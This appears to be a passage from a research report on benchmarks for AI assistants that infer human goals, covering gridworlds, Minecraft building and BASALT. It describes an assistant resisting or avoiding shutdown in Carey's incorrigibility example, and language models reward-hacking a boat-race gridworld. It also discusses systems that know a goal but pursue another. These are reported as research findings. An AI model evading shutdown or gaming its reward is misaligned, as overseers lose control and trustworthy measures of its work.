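Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, also keep their grids small to avoid confounding factors. An agent that fails in a complicated world may have been unable to recognise objects or plan a route, so a poor score alone is not evidence that it was pursuing the wrong objective. But they consider the 2017 gridworlds arguably too simple, because those tasks leave out essential objectives. In one of their own tasks, the agent needs both food and drink. It is penalised for too much or too little of either, and extra food can't make up for thirst. This combination of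 a simple map and more complicated objectives would also suit assistance benchmarks. For example, a person in a small kitchen could want dinner soon but also want to do some of the cooking.

Even in a small task, a failure can have more than one cause. Gemini-3-Flash produced no speed-up in the 10 by 10 construction grid but nearly matched the best model in the simulated apartments. A researcher who used the grid to screen out weak models would have excluded one that could help in a more complicated setting.

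A passing score can be just as misleading. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of the 2017 gridworlds. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the highest possible hidden score on the off-switch task by walking straight onto the interruption square. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the letter marking the square for an object to collect.

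### When the right goal is missing from the list

Most of the benchmarks in this report give the assistant a set of possible goals that includes the real one. If the set leaves out the real goal, the assistant can't learn it by Bayes' rule, because a goal with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the person does. Suppose someone in the two-shape block game wants a plain tower, with both new blocks on top of the stack, but the assistant considers only the wide and tall shapes. When the person puts a block on top, the assistant becomes certain that they want the tall shape and puts the last block beside the stack.

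*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a related error can take away a person's control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved that an assistant uncertain about the goal has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction, because the instruction is evidence about what the person wants. Carey's counterexample has two equally likely goals, θ = 0 and θ = 1. The assistant can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. In a tenth of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the assistant calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

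| Goal | Safe action | Risky action | Risky action, as the faulty assistant values it |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty assistant prefers the risky action under both goals, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. Even if the person communicates θ perfectly and every working assistant responds correctly, the average result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

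A shutdown option worth 0 points doesn't help, because the faulty assistant expects at least 2 points from continuing. Carey then considers an assistant with a built-in rule to shut down when told to. The person can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the assistant starts on the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. This fails if the assistant can avoid the place where the button works.

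Rewarding the assistant for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, a working assistant will shut down too, and the person gets nothing. If the reward only offsets what the assistant expects to lose by shutting down, its choice depends on whether avoiding the button slightly lowers or slightly raises its expected reward. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program contains serious mistakes.

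The size of the loss depends on Carey's numbers. With the same payoffs, the best average becomes positive if fewer than about 6 percent of assistants are faulty. But the argument against relying on uncertainty about θ doesn't depend on that percentage, since the theorem assumes that the assistant's beliefs about the goal are correct. Sign errors are also easy to make. The published reward formula for the Minecraft game contains one. The training code presumably doesn't, since the assistant could hardly have learned to build with that error.

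*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which an assistance-game agent never keeps running when an attentive person would ask it to stop. Among other things, the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know what the person has observed. A designer can meet these conditions in a grid environment, but they are much harder to guarantee elsewhere. Benchmarks could test what happens without such guarantees by sometimes giving the person a goal outside the set the agent considers, then scoring whether the agent stops, asks or continues with false confidence.

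### Opposite goals that explain the same behaviour

An assistant with a complete list of goals still needs to know how people's goals lead to their actions. If someone working from home eats biscuits every morning and leaves the fruit, an assistant could explain this in at least four ways, each calling for different help.

| What the person wants | How they choose | What would help |
|---|---|---|
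| Biscuits | They do what they want | Buy more biscuits |
| To avoid biscuits | They always do the opposite of what they want | Remove the biscuits |
| Nothing in particular | They follow a fixed habit | Leave the kitchen alone |
| To eat fruit | They give in to temptation | Put the fruit within reach and the biscuits away |

More observation doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to predict the same behaviour in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They call the rule that turns a person's reward into actions a *planner*, and show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour, as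 in the third row.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reliably identify the person's goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. A few more lines can then add a planner that maximises immediate reward and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. This explanation is about as simple as any can be, but it doesn't show what the person wants.

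Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little to a program, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. A realistic explanation is probably longer than the empty ones because it has to describe people's biases in detail, such as the fact that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the realistic explanation is longer, and their proofs assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

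The Boltzmann model, which many benchmark assistants use, has the same ambiguity, because exp(β · Q) stays the same if β and Q both change sign. Designers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what is good for them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because observation alone can't supply them.

An assistant can also learn in training how goals relate to behaviour, as AssistanceZero did using real house plans, but nobody has a comparable record of what people wanted in everyday life. If the assistant asks people, it has to interpret their answers like any other behaviour, and people can be wrong about what they want.

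The theorem doesn't make the problem hopeless in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Language models may pick up many of these assumptions from human writing. A benchmark can test whether the assumptions lead a model to help the people in the test well, but only if the designer has an independent way of knowing what those people want.

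### Tasks with no written reward

The Minecraft building game has such a standard, because its hidden goal is an exact plan. MineRL BASALT, a series of competitions that began in 2021, also uses Minecraft, but for tasks that are hard to describe with a reward formula. It isn't an assistance game, since each agent works alone and its developers know the task. According to the original proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), developers get a short description in English, and human judges evaluate the results against it.

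Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, turned the competition into a standard benchmark with four such tasks:

- find a cave;
- make a waterfall and take a picture of it;
- build a pen next to a village house and put a matching pair of farm animals inside;
- build a house in the style of the surrounding village without damaging the village.

VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning* explains why the organisers didn't take an existing game, hide its score and test whether agents could learn from people instead. In the Atari game Breakout, for instance, a player must keep returning the ball or lose, so an agent that had learned only to stay alive could still score well.

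BASALT's judges watch videos of two players attempting the same task and say which did better. The TrueSkill rating system turns these choices into scores. The published evaluations of the 2022 competition include two human experts, who both co-wrote the benchmark paper.

| Player | Normalised TrueSkill score |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, a competition entry | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, a competition entry | 0.13 |
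| Program that imitates recorded players | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

These results are too old to show how far current models are from human players, but they show that the judges could reliably tell a good attempt from a random one without a reward formula. A judge can recognise that a house suits the village, or that an agent has wrecked someone's garden, even if nobody thought to write a rule against it.

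Human judgments take a lot of time. The 2022 evaluation used 65 paid workers, who spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes on each. Milani and colleagues published the results so that other researchers could compare a new agent with 17 existing players without starting again. For quick experiments, they also added a task with an ordinary reward, and they suggested monitoring training by counting movements or placed blocks. They warned against training agents to maximise these counts, because agents could easily exploit them.

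The ratings are also relative, so they show which agents judges prefer but don't provide the fixed upper and lower scores that a normalised score needs. An overall ranking can hide differences between tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the three winning teams in the first competition used very different methods and did well on different tasks.

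BASALT solves the problem of writing down a goal but doesn't test whether an assistant can discover one person's private goal. A better test of this would let people decide what to build, tell the assistant only part of it and judge the result themselves. But the assistant's suggestions might change what people wanted, which would make it hard to compare two assistants on the same goal.

### Knowing a goal and pursuing it

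Alignment requires an AI system to act on a person's goal as well as to know it. A system could predict a person's wishes accurately and use that knowledge for another purpose, just as a salesperson can know exactly what a customer needs and sell them something else.

Most assistance benchmarks can't show whether an assistant that learns a person's goal will also pursue it, because the assistant either trains on the true shared reward or has a planner that pursues whatever goal it infers. In the Minecraft game, the simulator scores every block against the real plan, so learning the plan and acting on it both increase the assistant's reward. A general-purpose language model might instead train on human ratings or automatic tests, which reward apparent success. Its knowledge of what people want could then help it get good ratings without helping them.

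Supporters of assistance games could reply that this is why developers should make the person's real goal the objective, but developers usually have no access to that goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having a language model judge the results instead. If that model overlooked something, the assistant would again have an incentive to do well by the model's standard at the expense of the person's.

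The 2017 gridworlds let researchers study this because they separate the visible reward from the intended result. In the boat race, an agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth on one arrow. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, and the models learned to step back and forth. Their visible score rose to about 22, while their hidden score for laps ended near zero out of a maximum of about 50.

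This is good evidence that training can reinforce the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't show that the models knew the goal and ignored it, because the prompts never mentioned laps. In a separate test without further training, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, so the missing instruction explained much of its failure. The remaining gap could come from poor navigation or a tendency to pursue something else.

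An assistance benchmark could combine the two designs. For example, an assistant could learn to predict the whole house while its training reward counts only the blocks visible from the front. If it predicts the back wall correctly but never helps build it, the researchers have direct evidence that it knows about part of the goal and doesn't pursue it. That result would be unsurprising, since nothing in training rewards the back wall. The useful experiment would add a method meant to fix the problem, such as letting the person correct the assistant, and test whether the assistant then helps build the back wall.

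An AI agent working outside games may exceed its authority because it misunderstood the limits or because it disregarded them. A test of goal learning would help with the first problem but could miss the second.

### Whether success carries over to larger tasks

There is little direct evidence about whether methods that work in these games also work in larger tasks. Çağatan and Zhao found that most failures persisted as the trained models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but they ran all their tests in the same kind of grid. They say an important next step is a demonstration with agents that write code or use software tools.

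*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* pairs five gridworlds with text scenarios that contain the same dangers in realistic work, such as moving a database or handling support tickets. If methods ranked the same in both, researchers would have a better reason to trust the gridworlds. Assistance benchmarks need similar pairs, in which the hidden goal keeps the same structure but the setting becomes more realistic.

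Researchers also disagree about how much a success would mean. In an online discussion of alignment, one writer proposed a benchmark based on recordings of beginners playing a video game. The AI sees what the beginners did but not their scores, and then has to play well in their place. Copying them isn't enough, because they try to get a high score but play badly.

In a harder version, the AI plays alongside a program that imitates the recorded people. The AI sees neither the recordings nor the score, and has to help the imitator do well. The writer said that good results on this version would make them much more optimistic about solving alignment. Another participant thought the idea was a reasonable way to encourage academic work on value learning but wouldn't prioritize it, because they didn't expect the problem with advanced AI to be an inability to learn human values.

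The sceptic's case has become stronger in some ways. Gemini-3-Flash helped real people with simulated household tasks without special training, so everyday goal inference may keep improving as general models do. If the main danger is a system that understands people's goals but pursues different ones, even a perfect score on goal learning would not reduce that danger.

The writer who proposed the benchmark could answer that an assistant can know about values in general without having an account of them precise enough to act on. An assistant that optimises a slightly wrong account may do well at first and then do harm as it gets better at optimising. Researchers can measure when this happens in a game with an exact score, but in many written tasks they might not notice if a system gave a plausible but false description of what its actions would achieve.

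The harder proposal resembles the Minecraft game, where the assistant helps a model that imitates recorded builders. But AssistanceZero was trained on the true reward, which the proposal does not allow. MindZero comes closer to the proposal because its models learn to infer goals without seeing the right answers. It still has to be given an estimate of how likely people with each goal are to take each action, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

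Researchers could help decide between the two writers' views by training an assistant without showing it the true reward, then gradually giving it more computing power to optimise the goal it has inferred. If the person's real score kept rising, that would support the hope that value learning can work at larger scales. If the score rose and then fell, they could ask the assistant what the person wanted. A wrong answer would point to a failure of value learning, while a correct one would support the sceptic, because the assistant would have identified the goal even as its actions moved the person further from it.
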